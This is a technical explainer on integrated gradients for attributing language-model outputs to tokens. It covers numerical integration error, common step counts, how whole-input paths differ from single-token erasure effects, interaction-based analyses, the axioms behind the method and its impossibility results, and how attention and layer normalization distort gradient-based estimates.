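In the film review, M is 3.46, so the bound is 1.73/T, or 0.087 for 20 steps. The actual error is only 0.014, because errors of opposite sign cancel. When the slope changes smoothly, the remaining error is approximately half the difference between the slopes at the two ends, divided by T. Here that is (0.630 − 0.106)/(2T) = 0.262/T, or 0.013 for 20 steps.

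Kinks in the score slow the sum's convergence less than one might expect. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2, the sum gives 0.8 with 5 steps and about 0.99 with 101, where the exact value is 1. For any odd number of steps T, the error is exactly 1/T.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) also derives the error from each step when the steps are unequal. The error is about half the rate at which the gradient changes there, multiplied by the square of the step's length. A rapidly changing gradient therefore adds the most error where the steps are long.

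In a test of InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs, the sum of the attributions differed from the change in score by 71% of that change with 16 points on the line, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. The gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way from the black baseline to the photograph, where the image became bright enough for the network to recognize. Few of the equally spaced points fell in that stretch.

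Equally spaced steps can give a badly wrong estimate when the score has very fine structure. In the previous section we added the ripple 0.001 × sin(2000πa), which raised the one-step estimate by 6.28. The ripple repeats every 0.001, so with 50 or 100 equal steps every point falls at the same place in its cycle, where its slope is 2π. Both sums are about 7.14 instead of 0.863, so doubling T from 50 to 100 would wrongly suggest that the estimate had converged. The completeness check shows the error immediately. With 30 steps, the ripple's slopes happen to cancel, so it causes no error.

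### Better rules for the same integral

The sum in the algorithm is a Riemann sum, and there are more accurate rules. The trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, so the sum includes the baseline and gives the line's two endpoints half weight. If the slope changes smoothly, the error is roughly proportional to 1/T², so ten times as many steps make it about a hundred times smaller.

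Gauss–Legendre quadrature also changes the positions of the points, spacing them unevenly and giving them unequal weights. A rule with K points is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2K − 1 (*A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature*, 2026), so four points give the exact integral if the slope along the line is a polynomial of degree 7 or less. For other smooth functions, the error usually shrinks much faster than that of equally spaced rules as points are added.

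For the film review, whose exact effect is 0.863, the three rules give:

| T | Riemann sum with the input, without the baseline | Trapezoid rule | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.368 | 1.180 |
| 4 | 0.779 | 0.845 | 0.866 |
| 20 | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| 100 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.863 |

The trapezoid rule needs one more gradient than the other two, since T steps have T + 1 endpoints. Four Gauss–Legendre points give a closer estimate here than 20 steps of the plain sum. A single point gives an impossible estimate, a drop of 1.18 in a probability, because it falls at a = 0.5, where the score is steep. The advantage of both better rules depends on the slope changing smoothly, so kinks reduce it.

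Random sampling is the least efficient way to choose points on the line. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average attributions over baselines drawn at random from the line. They prove that this average equals a weighted integral along the line, which a Riemann sum can approximate. For smooth models, using the Riemann sum with T points reduces the error from order 1/√T to order 1/T. Halving the error then takes twice as many points, rather than the four times as many that random sampling needs.

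Another approach places points where the gradient changes fastest. Swain and Singhi estimate where this happens from 200 images and then use the same points for every other image, so they need to search only once per model. With 16 points, this reduced the gap in the total from 71% to 40%, about the same as with 32 equally spaced points. With 128 points, the gap barely changed, from 6.6% to 6.5%.

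*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates its points where the model's output changes. The scheme is meant for the paper's own variant of integrated gradients, which gives that region more weight. The paper reports that the scheme makes only a minor difference to ordinary integrated gradients.

One can also design the model so that a quadrature rule gives the exact integral. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a network for graph-structured data entirely from polynomial operations. Each of its L blocks at most doubles the degree, so the score has degree at most 2^L and its slope along the line has degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature is then exact, apart from rounding, with 2^(L−1) points, which is four points for a network with three blocks.

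This works only for the logit, because the softmax is not a polynomial. It also does not work for ordinary transformers, whose attention and normalization layers are not polynomials either. Swain and Singhi describe a similar limit for ExactLine, which computes the integral exactly for networks made only of piecewise linear operations and so cannot handle attention or layer normalization. ExactLine also needs around 14,000 gradients per image for large models.

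### How many steps people use

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the change in score. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because they found it highly nonlinear. These figures come from the networks of that time, but people still recommend them.

Default step counts in current software are near the low end. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, from a popular library for PyTorch models, uses 50 Gauss–Legendre points by default and also offers four kinds of Riemann sum, including the trapezoid rule. Seldon's *integrated gradients* has the same defaults. DEEL's *integrated gradients* and TensorFlow's tutorial both use the trapezoid rule. The tutorial sets T to 50 by default but warns that an accurate integral can take thousands of steps.

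Captum returns only the attributions by default, but users can also request the convergence delta, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score. They can also switch off the multiplication in step 5 to get the averaged gradient. This measures sensitivity, like the gradient at the input, and its values no longer add up to the change in score.

Fifty points may be too few for a large language model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports the gap at nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The gap hardly changed beyond about 500 steps for models in the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. A Qwen model needed more steps and its results varied more, so the researchers used 1,000 steps for it. They suspect that differences in architecture explain this, but did not test it. Achara and colleagues, who sample their points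 at random, used 512 samples for a model with 3 billion parameters and three sets of 1,024 for one with 7 billion.

Image researchers often settle on a round number. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, uses 200 steps in its comparisons.

A study that averages over many attributions may need fewer steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses seven steps to attribute a language model's behavior and bases its main result on a difference in how similar the attributions are. The researchers repeated the analysis with fewer steps. The difference was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, 0.31 with four, and between 0.26 and 0.29 with five to seven. Four steps would have led to the same conclusion as seven. One step would have left the conclusion in doubt, because the 95% confidence interval included zero. However, the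 individual attributions could still be inaccurate even when their average is stable.

### When the total is right and the tokens are wrong

The completeness check compares one number with another, so it tests only the total. Suppose that two tokens, scaled by a and c, contribute separately to the score:

a² + 2c − c²

At full size each token contributes 1 to the score, so erasing either one lowers the score by 1. With a single step, the slopes at a = 1 and c = 1 are 2 and 0, so the first token gets 2 and the second gets 0. These add up to 2, which is exactly the change in score when both tokens go to zero, so the check passes.

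With four steps of the plain sum, the tokens get 1.25 and 0.75, and the total is again exactly 2. The total is 2 for every T because the errors for the two tokens always cancel. The trapezoid rule gives the correct values of 1 and 1 even with one step, but we could construct a similar example for it with more complicated curves.

Swain and Singhi make the general point that positive and negative errors partly offset each other in the sum. The gap in the total is therefore a lower bound on the combined size of the individual errors. A small gap is only weak evidence that the individual errors are small, although a large one proves that something is wrong.

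To check the attributions of individual tokens, we can compare each one with its value at a much larger T. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for 16,384 paths through an image network, with 512 steps as the reference. With 64 steps, the errors of individual paths were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. With eight steps, the error in the total was already below 1%, but every contribution came out as exactly zero for 179 images, which the researchers left out.

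Comparing only the ranking of the attributions is less safe. Achara and colleagues constructed examples in which the ranking stayed stable while the values were inaccurate. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which attributes image classifications to concepts such as stripes, sensibly measures both the average error and the agreement in rank when it compares attributions from 20 to 200 steps with those from 300.

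A method can even pass the check by construction, which makes the check uninformative. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability of a predicted token among a model's layers by following the model's internal state from one layer to the next. It assigns each step the actual change in probability, rather than a gradient multiplied by the step. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel when the changes are added, and the total is exact with 4 steps or with 64.

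This causes no problem for layers, since each stretch of the path belongs to one layer. When many tokens move at once, they produce the observed change together, so we would still need the gradients to divide it among them. We could rescale the tokens' shares at each step so that they add up to the observed change. But the total would then be right even with very coarse steps, so we could no longer use an error in the total to detect that T was too small.

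Completeness doesn't determine the individual attributions, because it is a single equation and a text of n tokens has n unknown attributions. In the review with both "superb" and "flawless", erasing the two words together lowers the score by 0.881. Attributions of 0.4405 each satisfy the equation, but so do 0.881 and 0, or 2 and −1.119. Wang and colleagues warn that axioms such as completeness may not be enough to guarantee a meaningful explanation. Even if we compute the integral exactly, the way integrated gradients divides the total depends on the path.

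## Moving one token or all of them: what the path integral measures

Standard integrated gradients uses a whole-input path, which moves every token's embedding to the baseline at the same time. A one-token path moves only one embedding, and the integral along it is that token's erasure effect. The integral along the whole-input path gives the token a share of the joint erasure effect, which is the change in score when every token goes to the baseline. The two formulas look almost the same, so this share is easily mistaken for the effect of removing the token.

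### One-token paths

Ancona and colleagues write the effect of setting one input to zero as an integral. In the notation used here,

E_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(x_1, …, a·x_i, …, x_n) da

This is completeness applied to a path on which only one token moves. It holds no matter how nonlinear the score is or how strongly the token interacts with the others.

However, the integral is an inefficient way to compute the erasure effect, since one extra forward pass gives the same number. Integrating adds only a breakdown of the effect by embedding coordinate, and most users immediately sum over the coordinates.

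*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) nevertheless proposed one-token paths for explaining language models, to keep the intermediate sentences close to the original. If all words change together, a sentence halfway along the path may have no clear meaning, or a very different one. Sanyal and Ren had already objected that points on a straight line between embeddings do not represent text, and they bent the path toward the embeddings of real words. Enguehard kept the line straight but moved one word at a time, from the mask token's embedding to the word's own, leaving the other words unchanged.

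The method adds up the coordinates of each word's attribution, which gives

f(x) − f(x with word i masked)

Enguehard describes this equation as a form of completeness that holds for each word separately. With accurate integration, each word's total is therefore the effect of replacing that word with a mask token, which makes the method a form of leave-one-out. A final step divides all the totals by the norm of the full attribution vector. The signs and ranking stay the same, but the totals no longer show how far the score would fall.

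The method needs far more computation than leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn. For a 25-word sentence and 50 steps, it needs 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes, while leave-one-out needs 26 forward passes. Enguehard reports that running the method on 2,000 film reviews took around five days with the model BERT on one graphics card. Leave-one-out would replace every fifty forward and backward passes with one forward pass, so it should take a few hours at most. The paper finds that the method usually does better than five other gradient-based methods, but does not compare it with leave-one-out.

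The paper also reports the gap between the sum of the attributions and the effect of masking the whole sentence. With 50 steps, the gap was 4.82 for one-token paths and 0.304 for standard integrated gradients. Increasing to 250 steps reduced the gap for standard integrated gradients to 0.055. The gap for one-token paths was almost the same with 10 steps (4.93) as with 50, and more steps cannot close it, because the effects of masking single words need not add up to the effect of masking all of them.

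### Whole-input paths

With a zero baseline, standard integrated gradients gives token i

IG_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(a·x_1, …, a·x_i, …, a·x_n) da

The only change from the one-token formula is that the factor a now multiplies the other tokens too. Halfway along the path, we measure the token's slope in a text where every token is at half strength. If the slope depends on the other tokens, we get a different average slope and so a different attribution.

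In the film review with both "superb" and "flawless", erasing either word alone lowers the score by only 0.018. Suppose the integration path moves both words to the baseline together and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Because the words have identical roles, integrated gradients gives each one half of their joint effect of 0.881, or 0.44, which is about 25 times the effect of erasing that word alone. Input-times-gradient gives each word almost nothing, but its absolute error is only 0.018, compared with 0.42 for integrated gradients.

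Three simpler scores show the same disagreement without the sigmoid. Let x and y be two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, and let the baseline be zero. Each cell gives the value for x, then the value for y.

| Score and input | Erasure effects | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| min(1, x + y) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
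| min(x, y) at (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Erasing either token takes the score xy from 1 to 0, so each token's erasure effect is 1. Along the whole-input path, the score's slope with respect to x equals the current value of y, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½.

Either token alone keeps the score min(1, x + y) at 1, so both erasure effects and both gradients are 0. When both tokens are scaled down together along the whole-input path, the score stays at 1 until they reach half strength, then falls with slope 1 in each token, so the integrated gradient is ½ for each.

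For min(x, y) at (1, 3), input-times-gradient and integrated gradients both attribute 0 to y, although erasing y lowers the score from 1 to 0. On the path that moves only y, y falls from 3 to 0 while x stays at 1. The score stays at 1 until y reaches 1, then falls with y. On the path that moves both inputs together, y is always three times as large as x, so it is never the smaller input and the gradient with respect to y is always 0.

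So integrated gradients is not always the better estimate of the effect of removing one token. For these scores, it is never more accurate than input-times-gradient, and for two of them it is wrong where input-times-gradient is exact. But for the score a² + 2c − c² from the previous section, the exact integral matches both erasure effects, while input-times-gradient gets both wrong.

The score a² + 2c − c² has curvature but no interaction between its tokens. Without interactions, a token's slope doesn't depend on the other tokens, so the whole-input path gives the same result as the one-token path. Input-times-gradient is exact if the score changes linearly as each token moves alone to its baseline, even when tokens interact, as in xy. Real models generally have both curvature and interactions, and we can't tell in advance which causes the larger error.

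Ancona and colleagues found that single removals and integrated gradients can differ on images in the same way. For a picture of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, but single-pixel removal did not. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, using the ranking from single removals changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, using the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that no single empty pixel in the middle of a zero matters much, although many of them together do.

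### How each method counts an interaction

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) explains such differences by expanding the score in a Taylor series around the baseline. With a zero baseline, every term is a number multiplied by powers of the inputs, such as 3x or 2x²y. The paper calls a term with one variable an independent effect and a term with several variables an interaction effect. Setting a variable to zero makes every product containing it zero, so removing one variable removes every interaction it takes part in.

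In their example, a network recognizes a study room from the objects in a picture. Its score is

3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three objects present, the score is 5. Removing the book lowers it by 5, removing the desk lowers it by 2, and so does removing the lamp. These effects add up to 9 because the interaction, which is worth 2, counts in full for each of its three members. Integrated gradients divides the interaction into thirds. It gives the book 3.67 and the other two objects 0.67 each, which adds up to 5.

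The general rule uses the degree of a token in a term, which is the number of factors the token contributes. In x²y, the degree of x is 2 and the degree of y is 1. When a token's embedding has many coordinates, its degree counts the factors from all of them.

| Quantity | What token i receives from a term | For x²y at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure effect | The whole term | 1, 1 |
| Input-times-gradient | The term times the token's degree | 2, 1 |
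| Integrated gradients | The term times the token's degree, divided by the total degree | ⅔, ⅓ |
| Shapley value | An equal share for each token in the term | ½, ½ |

Deng and colleagues prove the rules for single removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values, which average a token's effect over different contexts. For input-times-gradient, they instead replace the model with a linear one that has no interactions. But if we expand the score itself, the input-times-gradient rule follows from differentiation. For example, the derivative of x² is 2x, and multiplying by x gives 2x², twice the original term.

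This explains the result for xy. Each token has degree 1, so input-times-gradient gives each token the full term, as erasure does. Integrated gradients gives each token half, because it divides the term by its total degree of 2. For a term with ten tokens of degree 1, integrated gradients would give each token a tenth of its erasure effect.

The scores with a minimum have kinks, so they have no Taylor series that covers the whole path. However, Deng and colleagues prove that all the interaction terms for a given set of variables add up to a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which we can compute without derivatives. For two tokens it is

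f(both) − f(only x) − f(only y) + f(neither)

For min(1, x + y), the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each token alone raises the output by 1, and the interaction corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Erasure adds the full interaction to each token's score, giving 1 − 1 = 0, while integrated gradients adds half, giving 1 − ½ = ½. In the film review, "superb" and "flawless" each raise the output by 0.863 alone, and their interaction is −0.845. The erasure effect of each word is therefore 0.863 − 0.845 = 0.018, while integrated gradients gives each word 0.863 − 0.845/2 ≈ 0.44.

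For min(x, y) at (1, 3), the interaction is +1 and neither token raises the score alone. Shapley values would split the interaction equally, but integrated gradients gives all of it to x. Its split depends on the score at intermediate points as well as the scores with each token fully present or absent.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each variable all of its independent effect, divide each interaction only among the variables involved, and make those shares add up to the interaction's full value. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet all three requirements. Removing one variable at a time doesn't meet the last, because it counts the same interaction more than once. But that requirement is for dividing a total. The effect of removing the desk from the picture includes the full 2, because the whole interaction disappears with it.

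### When the two methods agree and are both wrong

It might seem reassuring when integrated gradients and input-times-gradient give the same numbers. In some networks, though, they always do. Consider a network made of ReLUs and weighted sums, without any bias terms. If we multiply its input by a positive number a, every weighted sum is multiplied by a, and the ReLUs pass this factor on. The score therefore satisfies

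f(a·x) = a·f(x)

Along the straight line from zero to x, the score rises at a constant rate and each token's gradient stays the same. The average gradient along the line therefore equals the gradient at x, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals input-times-gradient wherever the gradient exists.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a more general result for scores with f(a·x) = a^k·f(x), where k is at least 1. The gradient at a point a·x along the line is then a^(k−1) times the gradient at x, and the integral of a^(k−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k. Integrated gradients is therefore input-times-gradient divided by k, so computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass. The score xy has k = 2, which is why the table has ½ for integrated gradients where it has 1 for input-times-gradient.

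For positive inputs, we can build min(x, y) from ReLUs without biases:

min(x, y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − x)

At (1, 3) the score is 3 − 2 = 1. Both methods give the attributions 1 and 0, which add up to the score and so pass the completeness check, but the erasure effect of y is 1, not 0. More integration steps would not help, because the score is linear along the whole-input path and one step already gives the exact sum. The score has a kink on y's own path, where neither method evaluates the model.

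The score min(1, x + y) can also be written with a ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), but this form has bias terms. Its kink stays at x + y = 1 when the input is scaled, so the whole-input path crosses it, and input-times-gradient and integrated gradients disagree.

### The case for sharing the total

Integrated gradients can be far from the effect of removal. The method uses the whole-input path because Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attributions that account for the whole score. They argue that this is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number. For example, if a network calculates an insurance premium from a customer's credit data, the attributions should add up to the premium.

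The motive is clearer in Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a method from economics in which the inputs are the participants' demands and the attributions are what each one pays. If two participants have demands x = y = 1 and each pays what the project would save without them, they pay a total of 2 when the cost is xy and nothing when it is min(1, x + y), although the project costs 1 in both cases. The Aumann–Shapley method gives each a share of ½ in both cases, so the payments add up to the cost.

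Sundararajan and colleagues state further requirements as axioms:

- *Implementation invariance:* two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- *Sensitivity:* a feature that alone accounts for a change in output gets a nonzero attribution, and a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- *Linearity:* if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
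- *Symmetry preservation:* if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have the same input and baseline values, they get equal attributions.

Erasure effects satisfy all of these. They depend only on the function, they are zero for unused features, and the effect in a sum of models is the sum of the effects in each. They fail only completeness, so the axiomatic case against using them as attributions depends on whether we want attributions to be shares of a total.

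Completeness does not determine the path either, because any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule about unused features, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

Neither claim holds as they stated it. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found counterexamples to the first in 2022, and Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to the second in 2021. The original argument failed partly because it borrowed a theorem about cost sharing, and neural networks differ from cost functions in ways that matter for the proof.

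The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A counterexample can therefore follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others, and still preserve symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the results by adding requirements. One is non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as inputs move from the baseline toward their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this, completeness, linearity and the rule about unused features are exactly those that average over paths that never turn back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out the straight line among methods that use one such path by requiring symmetry preservation and adding that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions.

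They also give other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. Each set either includes completeness or specifies a way of dividing product terms that implies it. So the corrected theorems justify integrated gradients as a way to divide the change in output among the inputs, but they do not show that a token's share approximates the effect of erasing it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

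They also point out that integrated gradients does not always exist. For max(x, y) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the whole path runs along the kink x = y, where the gradient is undefined. The same is true of min(x, y), which is why the table uses (1, 3). Software still returns some gradient at a kink, so the attributions can depend on the software's convention for choosing it.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that these axioms are too restrictive. They show that any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the rule about unused features equals input-times-gradient, measured from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also changes little when the model changes little, the size of the remainder is at most

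½ · L · d · M

In this bound, d is the number of input coordinates, M is the largest curvature of the score in any direction, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. The bound assumes that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. When the model is nearly linear, M is small, so all such methods give similar answers. The guarantee is weak for a language model because d is large. Ten tokens with 2,560 coordinates each give d = 25,600. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom from this set and build attributions for complex models from attributions for very simple ones.

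### Shapley values

Another way to share the total is to erase the tokens one at a time and assign each token the change that erasing it causes. The first token is erased from the full text, the second from a text that already lacks the first, and so on until none are left. The changes add up to the joint effect, but each token's share depends on the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each token's share over all possible orders.

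With two tokens there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of x is

½ · [E_x + f(only x) − f(neither)]

This is the average of its erasure effect in the full text and its effect when it stands alone. The average is (1 + 0)/2 = ½ for xy and (0 + 1)/2 = ½ for min(1, x + y), both the same as integrated gradients. For min(x, y) at (1, 3), each token gets ½, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Neither answer correctly estimates the effect of single removals, since removing either token lowers the output by 1.

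Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example meant to favor integrated gradients. In its simplest form, the score is x¹⁰⁰y with a zero baseline, which equals 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2). The Shapley value gives half of this to each input, which they call naive because x enters the product a hundred times. Integrated gradients gives x a share of 100/101. This seems a reasonable way to assign credit, but erasing y still takes the score to zero, an effect 101 times y's integrated-gradients attribution.

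Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An input of n tokens has n! orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten tokens, so programs usually sample some of them. For each order, the model runs on texts in which some tokens are fully present and others are absent. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that some of these combinations are very different from anything the model saw in training. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since no training text contains tokens at half strength.

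Despite its name, Sequential Integrated Gradients restores each word before moving the next, so it measures each removal starting from the full text.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a user can infer from attributions alone about how a model responds to small changes, such as whether the score would rise if a feature increased slightly. Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for answering such questions from the attribution has a better guarantee than random guessing.

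The proof changes the model away from the input while leaving it unchanged nearby. Suppose a score equals x for all x from 0 upward. At x = 1 the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1. Now replace the part below 0.9 with a line that reaches 5 at x = 0. The attribution becomes 1 − 5 = −4, although the two models respond identically to small changes around x = 1. Changes like this can combine any behavior near the input with any attribution. They require only two linear pieces outside the region of interest, which even small ReLU networks can represent.

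In both of these models, however, the attribution is exactly the erasure effect. The theorem is about small changes, while erasure goes all the way to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline lies outside the region they ask about, so their result does not directly apply to removal. They also prove that the plain gradient is always enough to determine whether the score is sensitive to a feature, if the change is small enough, but this does not make the gradient a good guide to removal.

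With several tokens, a similar problem does affect removal, as an example in the table shows. At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each token ½ for xy, for min(1, x + y) and for the linear score (x + y)/2. Removing either token alone lowers these scores by 1, 0 and ½ respectively. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell whether removing a token would erase the whole score, half of it or none of it.

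A worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested such models on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and used attributions to predict the effects. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include text, and changing a pixel slightly is quite different from deleting a word.

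The counterexamples do not have to be highly nonlinear, as the one above shows, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising on the grounds that a linear explanation cannot describe a highly nonlinear model. Its proposal to attribute scores to groups of features is more useful, because its own impossibility theorem shows that individual attributions can fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For "superb" and "flawless", a group attribution would report the joint effect of 0.881 without dividing it between the two words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem and proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

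Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. Their questions can take many runs, such as roughly 20,000 to detect whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. The erasure effect of a token is much easier to measure, because its definition specifies the one additional input on which to run the model.

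## Transformer components that defeat the estimates

Most current language models are transformers, and two standard transformer components, attention and layer normalization, can respond very unevenly as a token's embedding shrinks to zero. In the film review, all the curvature came from a sigmoid at the end, so we could avoid it by explaining the logit. Attention and normalization occur throughout the network, so we can't avoid their curvature by choosing a different score to explain.

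### Attention

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the token being updated, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. The dot product of a query and a key, scaled by a constant, is an attention logit. A softmax converts the logits to weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose two keys have attention logits of 6 and 0. The first has weight σ(6) = 0.9975. Setting its logit to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975. But the slope of σ at 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the actual drop.

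Erasing a token's embedding does more than change its key, because it also removes the token's value. Let the first token's value add 1 to the score and the second token's value add −1, each multiplied by its attention weight. If a scales the first token, the score is

a·σ(6a) − (1 − σ(6a))

Erasing the token lowers the score from 0.995 to −0.5, an effect of 1.495, whereas input-times-gradient gives 1.027. Losing the token's own value accounts for 0.998 of the true effect, which the estimate captures correctly. The other 0.498 arises because the second token's weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.5, and the estimate misses nearly all of it. Saturated attention therefore causes a smaller relative error for a whole token than for its key alone, unless the tokens that gain weight have a large effect on the score.

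In this example, the erased token still receives half of the attention, because the softmax gives weight to a token even when its logit is 0. Masking the token out of the softmax would give the second token all of the weight and raise the effect to 1.995.

The gradient can also vanish when two tokens have similar values. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. If s_j is the weight of token j and g_j is the slope of the score with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the attention logit is

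s_j · (g_j − Σ_k s_k g_k)

The bracket compares token j with the weighted average of all tokens, so it is close to zero if the tokens that receive most of the attention are interchangeable. For example, suppose two tokens have attention logits of 6 and values of 1, and a third has a logit of 0 and a value of 0. Lowering one of the high logits to 0 reduces the head's output only from 0.999 to 0.998, because most of that token's weight shifts to the other high-logit token. Lowering both reduces the output to 0.667. The linear estimate of the reduction is 0.004 for each logit, which is a small error for a single change, but the two estimates added together are far too small for the combined change.

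### Layer normalization

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation:

y = (x − mean(x)) / √(ε + Var(x))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Most models then apply a learned scale and shift, which we can treat as part of the next layer. If we double x, the numerator doubles and the denominator almost exactly doubles, so y hardly changes.

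Now suppose that a token's vector x enters the model only through such a layer. If we multiply x by a, the output becomes

y(a) = a·(x − mean(x)) / √(ε + a²·Var(x))

and its derivative at a = 1 is y multiplied by ε/(ε + Var(x)). By the chain rule, input-times-gradient on x is

x · ∇_x f = ε/(ε + Var(x)) × (y · ∇_y f)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the estimate is a hundred-thousandth of the one computed from the layer's output, so it is practically zero for every token, whatever the model does with the token. But setting x to zero also sets y to zero, which can change the score a great deal.

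Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the same relation in *XAI for Transformers*, which examines whether attributions keep their total as they pass through a layer. They write the factor as 1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x)), which equals ε/(ε + Var(x)), and call the result a "relevance collapse". The factor applies to the attribution summed over all the numbers that the layer normalizes together. In BERT, these are the coordinates of one token's vector, so the sum is that token's attribution.

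They also proved that attention does not preserve the total of the input-times-gradient values, and that the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the attention logits and the token vectors. In two trained transformers, they compared the sum of all input-times-gradient values with the output score. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated. This comparison shows that the problem also occurs in trained models, although it tests completeness rather than the effect of removing a token.

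Integrated gradients has a different problem with the same layer. The exact integral is correct, but it is hard to approximate numerically because almost all of the change happens very close to the baseline. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the output has 95% of its full size when a = 0.01. Fifty equal steps that include the input but not the baseline give a total of 0.029, but the true change is 1. The trapezoid rule includes the baseline, where the slope is 316, and gives 3.19. Fifty Gauss–Legendre points come within about 1% of the right answer because they are denser near both ends of the path. With BERT's usual ε of 10⁻¹² and the same variance, however, they also miss the steep part almost completely. The completeness check detects all of these failures.

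BERT adds a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding (which marks the sentence a token belongs to), and normalizes the sum before the first attention layer. The input-times-gradient estimate is close to zero if we multiply this sum by the gradient with respect to it. If we shrink only the word embedding, the sum changes direction as well as length, and the estimate is no longer close to zero.

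For example, let the word embedding be (2, −2, 0, 0), let the other two add up to (0, 0, 1, −1), and let the score be the first coordinate after normalization. The word embedding's scale a now gives

2a / √(2a² + 0.5)

if we leave out ε. Erasing the word lowers the score from 1.26 to 0, and input-times-gradient gives 0.25. The position and segment embeddings, with a variance of 0.5, now play the role of ε. They supply a fifth of the total variance, and the estimate is a fifth of the true effect. The curve is also much smoother, so 50 equal steps along the word's own path give 1.24.

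Taking the gradient after the normalization avoids the collapse at this layer. In the example, y · ∇_y f is 1.26. But this product estimates the effect of setting the normalized vector to zero, which removes the position along with the word. If the layer adds a learned shift and we take the gradient after the shift, the zero vector also differs from what the layer would output for a zero input.

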